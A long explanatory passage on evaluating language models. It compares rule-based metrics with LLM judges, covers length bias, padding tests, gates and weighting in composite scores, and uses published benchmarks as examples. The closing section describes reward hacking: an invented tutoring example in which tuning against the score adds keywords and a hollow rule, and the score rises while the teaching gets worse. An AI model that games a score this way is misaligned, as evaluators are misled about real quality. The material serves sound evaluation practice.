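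Correlations across models are also very uncertain because studies usually include so few models. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a multitrait-multimethod matrix to compare two personality questionnaires on 25 language models. Even with 25 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69.

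Mixing very good and very bad answers raises agreement in a similar way. In RECOM, the three judges' ratings had Krippendorff's alphas of 0.85 and 0.90, but half of the answers belonged to a different question from the one shown, and any competent judge gives those a low score. Krishnappa and colleagues note that alpha would be lower among the real answers alone, because those answers' scores vary less.

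### Length as a confound

Answer length can make two measures agree even when neither measures what it should. If longer answers contain more of the required words and the judge also gives longer answers higher scores, the keyword score will correlate with judged quality because of length alone.

The length of an answer can affect a judge's preferences. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a reference model's, got a length-controlled version in 2024. This version fits a regression to the judge's preferences and estimates what they would have been if the two answers had been equally long.

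Recent studies differ widely on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a clear association between length and score when judges scored medical answers against a rubric. It compared the scores the same judge gave to different answers to the same question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. An answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on average, and in simulated medical conversations the difference was more than a point. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between length and judged score. Within a single type of task, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge for length bias on their own prompts and rubric.

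The simplest method is to stratify, which means comparing only answers of similar length. The evaluator could divide the tutoring explanations into bands of 50 to 80, 81 to 110 and 111 to 150 words, and calculate the correlation between the code's scores and the judge's scores in each band. If the correlation is 0.5 overall but close to zero in every band, length probably explains the overall correlation.

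*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a similar measure for judges that compare pairs of answers. It defines length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge that is right 85% of the time on the first kind of pair and 65% on the second has a length bias of 20 points.

Partial correlation uses all the answers at once. If *r* is the correlation between two scores, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with length, then

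partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose the keyword score and judged quality correlate at 0.45, and their correlations with length are 0.50 and 0.60. The partial correlation controlling for length is 0.15 / 0.69, or about 0.22, so length accounts for about half of the apparent agreement. The formula assumes that both scores have a linear relationship with length, so stratifying by length is safer when both very short and very long answers score badly.

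RECOM shows how much a ranking of models can depend on length. Krishnappa and colleagues asked all five models for answers of under 50 words, but the models' average answer lengths ranged from 12 to 33 words. They tested whether each rule-based measure gave real answers higher scores than answers taken from other questions, and whether it separated the five models. They measured both with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. A *d* of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large.

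| Measure | Real answers against mismatched ones | Largest difference between models | Same, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | about 2 | below 0.1 | negligible |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

BERTScore precision measures how well each word of an answer matches some word in a person's reply. Apart from near ties, it ranked the models from shortest answers to longest, so its apparent separation of the models followed length. A short answer is easier to match completely with a short reply. MoverScore, another measure of word similarity, separated the models less, but adjusting for length reduced its separation only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the adjustment doesn't remove every difference.

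The judges rated models with longer average answers as more relevant, whereas BERTScore favored models with shorter ones. Both rankings mostly followed length, but an evaluator who saw only that they disagreed about the best model might conclude that BERTScore and the judges measured different qualities. However, Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings of quality, and the five models may have been about equally good.

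Controlling for length can also overcorrect and favor shorter answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined a benchmark that required the preferred answer in each pair to be no longer than the rejected one. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of its pairs.

### When longer answers really are better

The main objection to all these adjustments is that longer answers may deserve higher scores. Readers can learn more from an explanation that includes a reason and an example than from a single sentence, and a partial correlation removes this advantage along with any bias.

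Comparing judges with people partly answers the objection. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for human scores of the same answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, judges preferred longer responses by 17.3% and people by 12.9%, so people shared most of the judges' preference.

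But people may also prefer longer answers for bad reasons. Chen and colleagues tested rules that predicted people's votes from only the surface form of the answers, without regard to whether the content was right. These rules matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match about half. Evaluating a judge by its agreement with people's preferences therefore treats any bias in those preferences as correct.

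A padding test separates the effect of length on a judge's score from the effect of content. The evaluator adds words to an explanation without adding content, and has the judge score both versions. If the score goes up, the extra words caused it. The reverse test trims repetition from a long explanation to see whether its score falls. Judges can also change their verdicts by chance, so the evaluator should score the unedited versions twice and compare how often scores change with and without the edits.

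A good judge should ignore filler but reward useful content, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on both. When one answer was padded with filler, three judges preferred the padded version, one tended to prefer the shorter version, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete because the test had cut it off, all five preferred the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

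Stronger judges seem to be better at ignoring filler. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless text to answers and found a bias of 0.547 for a very small Qwen model but about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger ones.

It is hard to write padding that adds no meaning. Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific claims, and it used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67% of 46 padded claims, most annotators thought the claim's strength had changed. Telling the model to avoid such phrases didn't help, but a program that rejected them reduced the figure to 11%. In the tutoring suite, "as always happens" would be bad padding because it turns an example into a general claim. "Let's take this one step at a time" is safer, but a teacher should still read the pairs. Padding is also neutral only for some criteria. It shouldn't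 change a score for giving a general reason, but it should lower a score for concision.

A judge that never changes its verdict will pass every padding test, so the evaluator also needs edits that should change the verdict, such as deleting every sentence that gives the reason. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges with both kinds of edit. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when only formatting, word order or tone changed, but they changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit made a claim broader or more certain than the evidence allowed. The edits to claims were small, often a few words, and deleting a whole reason should be easier to notice.

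### A test against an outside outcome

Rule-based metrics and judge scores can agree with each other and still fail to predict anything useful. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested both against an outcome that neither scored. Eleven source models each wrote step-by-step solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues then trained five other models, the students, on each of the eleven datasets and tested them on other mathematics problems.

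The rule-based score came from a method for filtering an earlier dataset. It gives 30% of the weight to the number of words in the solution, 20% to how often "check" and "verify" appear, 25% to "perhaps" and "might", and 25% to "therefore" and "since". The program divides each keyword count by the length of the solution, then puts all four parts on the same scale. The judge, Qwen-3-32B, assessed accuracy, rigour, completeness, efficiency and presentation, and gave an overall score from 0 to 1.

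The table's first column is the correlation between a dataset's score and its students' results, averaged over the five students. The second is the partial correlation, calculated from the published scores. The third is the students' average test result when their training solutions were chosen using each score.

| | Correlation with students' results | Controlling for length | Test result after selection |
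|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score | 0.65 | 0.58 | 47.8 |
| Judged quality | 0.52 | 0.30 | 48.5 |
| Length alone | 0.53 | | 44.5 |
| Random choice | | | 44.0 |

A score made of word counts predicted the results better than the judge did, and length alone did about as well as the judge. Length made up 30% of the rule-based score, but that score's correlation with length was only 0.36, compared with 0.60 for judged quality, so controlling for length reduces the judge's figure much more. The judge also gave its four highest scores to datasets from Qwen-3 models, its own family, which could reflect either bias or good solutions.

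These correlations are weak evidence, because each is computed from only eleven datasets. The 95% interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.65, and about −0.1 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.52. Averaging over five students helps little, since all five trained on the same datasets.

The paper also reports absolute values, which hide whether a relationship is positive or negative. For the size of the source model, the absolute correlations for individual students range from 0.02 to 0.34, but the average is 0.01 because positive and negative correlations cancel out. For the three scores in the table, the correlations are positive for every student.

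The order changed when Yang and colleagues used the scores to select data. For each problem, they chose the highest-scoring of 33 solutions, three from each source model. The judge's choices gave better results than the rule-based score's choices for four of the five student models, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. For the fifth, the rule-based score's choices were better by 0.2 points. Always choosing the longest solution was worse than choosing at random for three of the five.

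This reversal may arise because the correlations compare whole datasets, while selection compares solutions to the same problem. When Yang and colleagues used the scores to choose between six source models, which also involves comparing whole datasets, the rule-based score did better, at 47.2 against 46.3. All these differences are small, so the explanation is only plausible.

Usefulness for training is also only one kind of quality. The share of correct answers in a dataset had a correlation of only 0.33 with the students' results, but a tutor's explanations still need to be correct. A better outcome to check the tutoring suite against would be how well beginners answer a new question after reading an explanation. A small experiment would show whether either kind of measure predicts learning.

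### Reading the disagreements

A correlation can't show why code and judge disagree about a particular explanation, so someone has to read some of them. The easiest way to organise this is to sort the explanations by whether they passed all the code checks and whether they passed all the judged criteria. With invented counts for 400 explanations:

| Code | Judge | Number | Likely meaning | Errors to look for |
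|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 220 | A good explanation that follows the instructions | A stock answer that satisfies both without teaching much |
| Pass | Fail | 60 | Follows the instructions but teaches badly, like the rule-keeping answer | A judge that is too strict or missed the reason |
| Fail | Pass | 80 | Teaches well but breaks a rule, like the buttons answer | A check that missed "paired" or misread formatting, or a judge that liked a long answer |
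| Fail | Fail | 40 | A bad explanation | A cut-off response, or a prompt that no response could satisfy |

People naturally start with the two groups where the code and the judge disagree, and most of the fixable errors are probably there. But both can be wrong about the same explanation, and those errors appear only in the two groups where the measures agree.

About 30 explanations from each group is a sensible start. By the rule of three, a random sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any cause that accounts for a tenth of the group. For a cause that accounts for a twentieth, the same chance requires about 60. The larger sample is worth taking from the group that passes both measures if the results will support an important decision, because nobody would otherwise notice the errors there. Reading 30 from each of the four groups, 120 in total, takes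 four hours at two minutes each.

The sample also gives a rough count of each kind of error. Suppose the code was wrong about 12 of the 30 sampled explanations that it failed and the judge passed. The 95% interval is 25% to 58%, so the code probably wrongly failed between 20 and 46 of the 80. If most of those contain "paired", one change to the list of accepted forms will fix them.

The reader should decide whether each explanation is good before seeing either verdict, then look at the judge's reason and the output of each check. It also helps to record which criterion caused the disagreement and which prompt the explanation answered, because ten disagreements about the same prompt may all have one cause. For a judge's error rates, Zhu recommends confidence intervals that group responses by question.

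After the random sample, the largest disagreements in both directions are worth reading. Han and colleagues did this with their judge and human raters. One speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 because the speaker had not stated it explicitly. Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher", and a model wrote that this person was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave that 2.22, and the judge gave it 5. If Han and colleagues had read only the cases where the judge was harsher than people, they would have concluded that it was too strict and missed that it also accepted claims with almost no support.

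## Combining the measures into one score or a pass decision

The code and the judge can still disagree after both have been corrected. The rule-keeping answer still follows the instructions but teaches badly, and the buttons answer still teaches well but lacks the word "pair". Someone choosing between two tutoring models, or deciding whether to release a new version, needs to turn results like these into one score or a yes-or-no decision. Any formula for this implies a view about which faults matter most, even if nobody chose that view deliberately.

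### Five formulas

Suppose each measure gives a score *x* from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1.

- **Weighted mean:** the score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. A strength pays for a weakness at a fixed rate. If a keyword has a weight of 0.1 and the reason has 0.2, two keywords make up for a missing reason. The formula assumes that this trade is acceptable, and that a tenth of a point means about the same on every scale.
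- **Gate times mean:** the score is *g* times the weighted mean, where *g* is 1 if the response passes every gate and 0 if it fails any of them. This assumes that failing a gate makes the rest of the response worthless.
- **Minimum:** the score is the lowest *x*, so no strength pays for anything. The scales have to be comparable, because the formula treats 0.6 on one measure as worse than 0.7 on another. It also picks out errors. If three judged scores should all be 0.8, and the judge independently marks each one too low 10% of the time, the minimum is too low for 27% of responses.
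- **All must pass:** the response passes if every measure reaches its own threshold. The measures don't need a common scale, but the result doesn't show how close a failed response came.
- **Fitted weights:** this is a weighted mean with weights from a regression on human ratings. It assumes that the ratings reflect what matters and that later responses will resemble the rated ones.

The table below shows how the two answers score on the suite's nine criteria. It groups the five coded criteria and the hybrid check as one family and the three judged criteria as another.

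| Formula | Rule-keeping answer | Buttons answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the nine criteria | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Mean of the two family averages | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the nine, with "contains 'pair'" as a gate | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mean of the nine, with "gives a general reason" as a gate | 0 | 0.89 |
| Lower of the two family averages | 0 | 0.83 |
| All nine must pass | fail | fail |

The buttons answer does better under four of the six formulas, but making the keyword a gate reverses the result. Requiring all nine criteria doesn't distinguish between the two answers.

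### How strict "all must pass" is

If a model passes each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Adding criteria therefore lowers the overall pass rate even if the model is just as good at each one, so a pass rate on ten criteria isn't comparable with a pass rate on six.

When a response must pass every check, measurement errors add up. If each check wrongly fails 2% of good responses and the errors are independent, ten checks will reject about 18% of good responses. An evaluator has to either make the false-fail rate of every check very low or relax the rule to allow one or two failures.

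Requiring success on repeated attempts is stricter still. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models followed formatting instructions scattered through long conversations about images. GPT-4o followed 65% of the instructions on average. When it answered each turn four times, all four answers followed every instruction in only 11% of cases. Although the models are old, a gap between the two figures would appear with any model that is good but inconsistent. The 11% figure is more useful if another program will reject any answer that breaks a rule.

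The result can also depend on whether the evaluator combines the scores before or after averaging over responses. Suppose two tutoring models each pass the keyword criterion on half of their explanations and the reason criterion on half. The first model passes both criteria on the same explanations, so half of its explanations are good. The second passes only one criterion on each explanation, so none are good. Both models have the same average on each criterion, so the evaluator can distinguish them only by combining the scores for each explanation before averaging.

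### Choosing the gates

A gate suits a requirement that no other quality can make up for. *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), recommends weighted scores for overall quality, with gates where failure is never acceptable. In financial services, for instance, the guide would fail a factually incorrect response, however complete it was.

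*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without a gate. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because it meets two minor criteria, while the correct answer meets only the essential one. A large enough weight on correctness would also fix this, but it would need to exceed the combined weight of all the minor criteria, and someone would have to raise it whenever more were added.

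A gate needs an accurate measure. The judge in the earlier worked table missed half of the bad explanations, so a gate that relied on it would pass them too. A gate also needs a low false-fail rate, since one wrong failure overrides every other score. Word limits and exact formats are easy to use as gates, but they should be gates only when breaking them makes the response unusable.

### What a gate did in a consulting benchmark

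*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) applied a mean, a gate and a pass rule to the same responses. Three research agents each completed 70 management-consulting tasks. Each task had about 15 yes-or-no checks, such as whether a figure was correct. Human experts, not a judge model, also scored every response from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format.

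If *V* is the percentage of checks passed and *R* is the average of the five expert scores, then

relaxed score = 0.5 × *V* + 0.5 × 100 × *R* / 3

The strict score is the same, except that it drops to 0 if any of the five criteria scored 0. The benchmark accepts a response if *V* is at least 80%, *R* is at least 2.5 and no criterion scored 0.

| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
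| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Average expert score (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Relaxed score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Strict score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Responses with at least one 0, out of 70 | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Some passages in the paper give the reverse order of agents, but its tables agree on this one.

The gate lowered Claude's score by 11.7 points and o3's by less than 0.1, which doubled the gap between them from about 11 points to 23. All 35 of o3's zeros came from only seven responses, so each of the seven must have scored zero on all five criteria, and the gate could hardly lower them further. Claude's 62 zeros were spread over 29 responses, many of which had earned credit on other criteria, and the gate lowered these 29 by an average of 28 points each. Asthana and colleagues note that o3's zeros are spread evenly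 over the five criteria and take this as a sign that o3 fails mildly, but the even spread comes from seven complete failures.

Whether Claude deserved that depends on which criteria it scored zero on. It most often scored zero on data integrity, in 22 responses, and a client may well prefer no report to one with invented figures. A zero for format is easier to forgive, but this gate treats both the same way.

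The acceptance rule's condition about zeros has no effect. Asthana and colleagues report that it didn't change any decision and keep it as a safeguard for future data, but it can never change one. A response with one zero and four perfect scores averages only 2.4, below the required 2.5. Checking a rule's arithmetic before using it would catch redundancies like this.

The acceptance rates are almost equal because the rule counts only the best responses. The agents had 11, 9 and 9 accepted responses, and the differences are well within chance. The strict scores of o3 and Claude differ significantly, mostly because o3 had fewer bad responses rather than more excellent ones. A client who plans to send reports out unread needs the acceptance rate, but the relaxed score is probably more useful to one whose staff will revise every report.

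Across all 210 responses, the checks and the expert scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. The paper lists experts as the graders of the checks too, so the same person may have scored both, which could have raised the correlation. Even so, only 29 of the 59 responses that passed at least 80% of their checks were accepted, because the experts' scores ruled out the other 30.

Assuming that checks are independent can greatly underestimate how often a model passes all of them. Gemini passed 58% of its checks on average. If the results had been independent, it would have passed all 15 or so on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 14.3%. Checks on the same response tend to pass or fail together because some tasks are easier than others and one early mistake can make many figures wrong.

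### Where the weights come from

The most common choice is to weight every criterion equally, which makes the balance between code and judge depend on how many criteria each has. In the tutoring suite, the three judged criteria have a third of the total weight. Adding twenty keyword checks would reduce their share to about a tenth, even if nobody had decided that teaching well mattered less. Evaluators can avoid this by first fixing the weight of each family and then dividing it among the criteria in that family.

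Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, set the balance separately for each task. Their benchmark tests agents that operate a phone for a user, with instructions such as "order lunch for me today". A program checks facts such as whether the order exists, and a judge scores how well the result suits the user's preferences. Then

score = *λ* × rule score + (1 − *λ*) × judge score

The weight *λ* is 1 for tasks that a program can check completely and 0 for tasks that only a judge can score. For tasks in between, the judge's weight grows with the share of requirements that depend on the user's preferences. If three of a task's four requirements depend on them, the judge's weight might be 0.75.

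This is more sensible than one weight for every task, but it assumes that the number of requirements shows their importance. Ordering food that the user is allergic to counts as only one broken requirement. The average over tasks also combines scores that depend on the judge to different degrees, so a lenient judge raises scores more on some tasks than on others. On 26 attempts that four people had rated, the combined score was closer to the people's average than the score from the rules alone. That supports including a judge but doesn't test the choice of weights.

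KnowU-Bench also reports a success rate, which counts only scores above 0.99. On the easier preference tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average score of 0.78, but their success rates were 44% and 35%. The weights hardly affect the success rate. With *λ* at 0.5, a score above 0.99 requires both parts to be above 0.98, so the weighted mean in effect requires both parts to pass. The weights matter much more for the average score, where a good order can partly make up for a missed preference.

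A language model can also choose the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* compared several ways of doing this on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. Asking the model for all the weights at once was slightly better than equal weights on four sets and slightly worse on two. The paper's own method is to ask the model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair of criteria and in both orders. If one criterion beats two others and those two tie, a preset ratio of 3 gives the first a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

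This method chose the preferred response more often than equal weights did on all six sets, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On RubricBench, for example, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the ratio and one other setting separately for each set. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for a list of distinct criteria of similar importance. They work badly when several criteria reward the same thing, and the easiest fix is to merge those criteria.

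### Fitting the weights to human ratings

If people have rated some responses overall, a regression can estimate the weights. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) automates the whole process. A language model proposes judged criteria for a task, and a search adds suitable measures from a collection of 48 existing ones. The program then converts every measure to z-scores by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

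The regression method, partial least squares, finds the weighted sum of the measures that has the highest covariance with the human ratings. In the version used here, each measure's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. The program keeps the five measures with the largest weights, refits the regression on them, and removes any of the model's own criteria that have a negative weight.

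This method works with few ratings and many overlapping measures, when ordinary regression would give very unstable weights. But it doesn't correct for the overlap. Two nearly identical measures of length would each get almost the full weight, so length would count twice.

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the fitted score correlated better with people's ratings than any alternative on all five main tasks. The margin was clear for product descriptions, where Kendall's tau was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a plain judge. It was tiny for chatbot helpfulness, at 0.342 against 0.334. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method failed on travel plans, a task with only 37 training examples. Its tau there was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for a plain judge.

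Ryan and colleagues found that results stopped improving after about 80 rated examples. With fewer, a measure can correlate with the ratings by luck and get a large weight. On their development data, the best single measure did better than the five-measure combination on two of the five tasks. An evaluator with 80 ratings should therefore hold some back to check whether the fitted weights beat both equal weights and the best single measure. Even if they do, the weights reflect what predicted the ratings, which may not be what should matter. If teachers happened to prefer longer explanations, a regression would give longer explanations higher scores.

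### Putting the scores on the same scale

A weighted mean needs a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the weights without anyone noticing. Epstein and colleagues combined a coded score from 0 to 1 with eight judged scores from 1 to 10, and gave the coded score a weight of 20 to make up for its shorter scale. Without that weight, following every instruction would have counted for less than two points on a single judged criterion. Even with it, the combined score's preferences had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's preferences. The scale may not be the cause, since they also found that the judge favoured answers from its own model.

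Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, published enough detail to follow a problem of scale through to the final ranking. Their benchmark, from April 2026, has 13 models answer 800 financial questions by calling data tools over several steps. It computes three metrics by program:

- **Tool-selection F1** measures how well the model's tool calls match those in a reference solution.
- **Step efficiency** is the number of turns in the reference solution divided by the number the model took, with a maximum of 1.
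- **Redundancy** is the share of tool calls that aren't exact duplicates of another call, so a higher score is better.

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores six more metrics from 1 to 5, including tool call relevance and answer correctness. The overall score is the unweighted average of all nine metrics after they are converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

The conversion divides the judged scores by 5, as the published totals imply and a worked example in the paper confirms. The lowest possible judged score is 1, so even the worst response earns 0.2 on each judged metric. A model that makes one irrelevant tool call and gives no answer scores 0 for tool selection, 1 for efficiency, 1 for redundancy and 0.2 on each of the six judged metrics, which gives it a total of 0.36.

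Using (score − 1) / 4 instead would put the worst judged score at 0 and the best at 1. I recalculated the figures below from the averages that Cao and colleagues published for each model.

| Model | Published total | Total with (score − 1) / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.508 | 0.403 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.412 | 0.290 |

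All 13 models stay in the same order, but the weakest, Qwen 3.5 9B, scores much lower. Most of its remaining 0.290 comes from perfect scores for efficiency and redundancy, which it gets because it hardly acts. Cao and colleagues call this behaviour degenerate and rightly warn against ranking models by efficiency alone, but the behaviour still raises an average score. One solution is to gate efficiency on correctness by counting it only for questions the model answered correctly.

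Another option is to use z-scores, which give every measure the same spread. This removes accidental differences in scale but can magnify trivial differences between models. In FinTrace, redundancy varies so little that a difference of 0.09 between two models is about three standard deviations, while a difference of 0.41 in tool selection is only two. Z-scores also depend on which models are compared, so adding a very weak model changes every model's score. For a suite that will run for years, fixed endpoints such as 1 and 5 are easier to interpret.

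### Effective weight

Each of the nine metrics in FinTrace has a stated weight of 11.1%. Its effective weight, or influence on the ranking, depends on how much it varies between models and whether it varies in the same direction as the other metrics. If *T* is the total score, one way to calculate it is

effective weight = *w* × covariance(*x*, *T*) / variance(*T*)

These shares always add up to 100%, because the variance of the total is the sum of each metric's weighted covariance with it. For the 13 models, with judged scores divided by 5 as in the published totals, they are:

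| Metric | Scored by | Lowest and highest model | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-selection F1 | code | 0.11 to 0.90 | 20.5% |
| Logical progression | judge | 0.26 to 0.90 | 19.4% |
| Task relevance | judge | 0.25 to 0.83 | 15.1% |
| Information use | judge | 0.21 to 0.65 | 13.0% |
| Progress | judge | 0.29 to 0.70 | 12.6% |
| Answer quality | judge | 0.29 to 0.67 | 11.3% |
| Correctness of the answer | judge | 0.29 to 0.60 | 8.5% |
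| Redundancy | code | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.7% |
| Step efficiency | code | 0.55 to 1.00 | −1.1% |

Redundancy is saturated (almost every model scores near the maximum), so it adds nearly the same amount to every total and hardly affects the ranking. The same would happen in the tutoring suite if every model used the word "odd" in 99% of its explanations. That check might still be worth keeping, because a sudden drop would reveal a problem.

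Step efficiency varies quite a lot between models, but it doesn't rise and fall with the other metrics. Its rank correlation with the total of the judged scores is about −0.19, because both very good and very bad models can take few steps. Including it raises the overall scores of some weak models and lowers those of some strong ones, and these effects roughly cancel out across the table. It can still change the order of two models. Kimi 2.5 is 0.004 ahead of Qwen 3.5 397B overall, but would be behind without it.

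Tool-selection F1 varies widely and ranks the models in almost the same order as the judged total (rank correlation of about 0.98), so it reinforces that order. The judged metrics also reinforce one another, perhaps partly because of a halo effect in the judge. Together, the three computed metrics have a third of the stated weight but only a fifth of the effective weight, and nearly all of that fifth comes from tool selection.

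The correctness of the final answer, which many users would consider the most important metric, has less than half the effective weight of tool selection. Cao and colleagues probably didn't intend that. The effective weights depend on which models are compared, and the weakest model alone accounts for about a third of the variance in the totals. A user choosing among the top three should recalculate the weights for those three.

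Raising a metric's stated weight can increase its effective weight, but it has little effect if the metric is saturated. Harder test questions would help more, because they would spread out the models' scores.

### Sensitivity checks

Since no set of weights is clearly right, an evaluator should test whether the conclusion depends on the choice of weights. The checks below use existing scores, except for the one that needs a second judge.

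The first step is to leave out each measure in turn and rank the models again. Cao and colleagues did this for all nine of their metrics, with 13 models. Five removals left the order unchanged. Each of the other four reversed the order of one of the 78 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.974.

The six judged metrics had two-thirds of the weight, and the three computed metrics had the rest. Giving the two families equal weight again produced a tau of 0.974, with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 swapping eighth and ninth place. Using the median of the nine metrics instead of the mean had the same effect.

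Then change the scaling. The order doesn't change with (score − 1) / 4, and z-scores don't change it either.

These results are reassuring, but all of them except the median rest on the assumption that strengths can offset weaknesses. Ranking the models by their lowest metric puts GPT-5.4 first, at 0.47 on the (score − 1) / 4 scale. The top two Claude models tie for second at 0.41, their score for correct answers. Testing only different weights would have missed this, so it is worth trying at least one different kind of formula.

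The consulting benchmark gave a similar result. Asthana and colleagues tried four other weightings of the checks and the expert scores, and no agent's strict score changed by more than 1.3 points, whereas removing the gate changed Claude's by 11.7 points. Evaluations that test the effect of the weights should also test the effect of the gates.

An evaluator can also replace the judge. FinTrace reports that two pairs of models swapped places in the ranking when DeepSeek V4 Pro rescored every response, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Several of the new totals don't match the new judge's published scores, though, and recalculating them gives three swapped pairs. Either way, the ranking changed much less than the scores did. Claude Opus 4.6's average for correct answers fell from 2.65 to 1.93, so a fixed pass mark that suited the first judge would be wrong for the second.

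The gap between two models' scores may be due to the particular questions in the test. To check this, an evaluator can draw many new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and rank the models on each one. If Kimi 2.5 came out ahead of Qwen 3.5 397B in only 60% of a thousand draws, the evaluator should call the two models tied.

A high tau is easy to get when the models differ as much as these 13 do. For a decision between two models, the useful result is how often each wins across defensible formulas and weights.

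### When a single score is good enough

Anyone who chooses one model combines the measures somehow, if only in their head. A written formula makes the trade-offs visible, applies them consistently to every model and lets other people dispute them. Fixing the formula before the results come in also prevents people from picking whichever measure favours their preferred model. The choice of measure matters in the consulting benchmark, where the strict score favours o3, but Gemini has the most responses that passed every check and came first on more tasks than either of the other two models.

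When the measures agree, the exact weights matter little. Suppose two measures have the same spread and a correlation of 0.80, like the checks and expert scores in that benchmark. A score that weights them equally then has a correlation of 0.99 with a score that weights them 25 to 75. If the two measures were unrelated, the correlation between the two scores would drop to 0.89, and the choice of weights could reverse many close comparisons.

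A single score is therefore good enough for tracking versions of one model, or for reducing twenty candidates to five, if the measures broadly agree and the ranking holds up under the checks above. It is a poor basis for choosing among the last few candidates when users care about one quality much more than the rest. In FinTrace, GPT-5.4 is third overall but has the highest score for correct answers from both judges. A bank that mainly needs correct answers should probably start with that model.

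A sensible rule for the tutoring suite might have two gates: correct arithmetic and, if the screen cuts off longer text, the word limit. The score would then be the average of the three judged criteria. Both sample answers pass the gates, and the rule-keeping answer scores 0 while the buttons answer scores 1. The keywords would have a separate pass rate. If the next lesson depends on the word "pair", however, that keyword becomes a third gate, and the buttons answer fails until someone adds it.

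## What happens when a model is trained or tuned on the mixed score

A composite score that ranks finished models well can become unreliable once someone trains a model or tunes a prompt against it. To rank models, the score only has to be accurate on the explanations they already write. Training or tuning produces new explanations and favors those that score higher. If adding a keyword raises the score more easily than giving a better reason, the model usually starts adding keywords first. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting the measure instead of doing the task better.

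### One bad step in the tutoring example

Suppose the tutoring team rewrites the model's prompt and keeps the rewrite if the mean of the nine criteria goes up. The buttons answer scores 0.89, because it lacks the word "pair". The new prompt tells the model to use all three keywords and to state a rule that always holds. The model now writes:

An even number of buttons splits into twos with none left over. An odd number leaves one over. Any two odd numbers each leave one over, so their sum is always even. For example, 7 plus 5 is 12. Using this rule, is 9 plus 3 odd or even?

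The verdicts here are invented:

| | Buttons answer | New answer, suite's verdicts | New answer, a teacher's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "pair" | no | yes | yes |
| Gives a reason that covers any two odd numbers | yes | yes | no |
| Closing question makes the student use the explanation | yes | yes | no |
| Other six criteria | all yes | all yes | all yes |
| Mean of the nine | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

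The team keeps the new prompt. The judge passes the sentence about "the same rule", which sounds general but never explains what happens to the two leftover buttons. A student can answer the closing question by repeating the rule. A student who had read the new answer could say that 9 plus 3 is even but, unlike one who had read the buttons answer, couldn't explain why. Making "pair" a gate would push the team further towards the new prompt, since the buttons answer would then score 0.

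Training repeats this kind of step thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, the measures give each response a score called the reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

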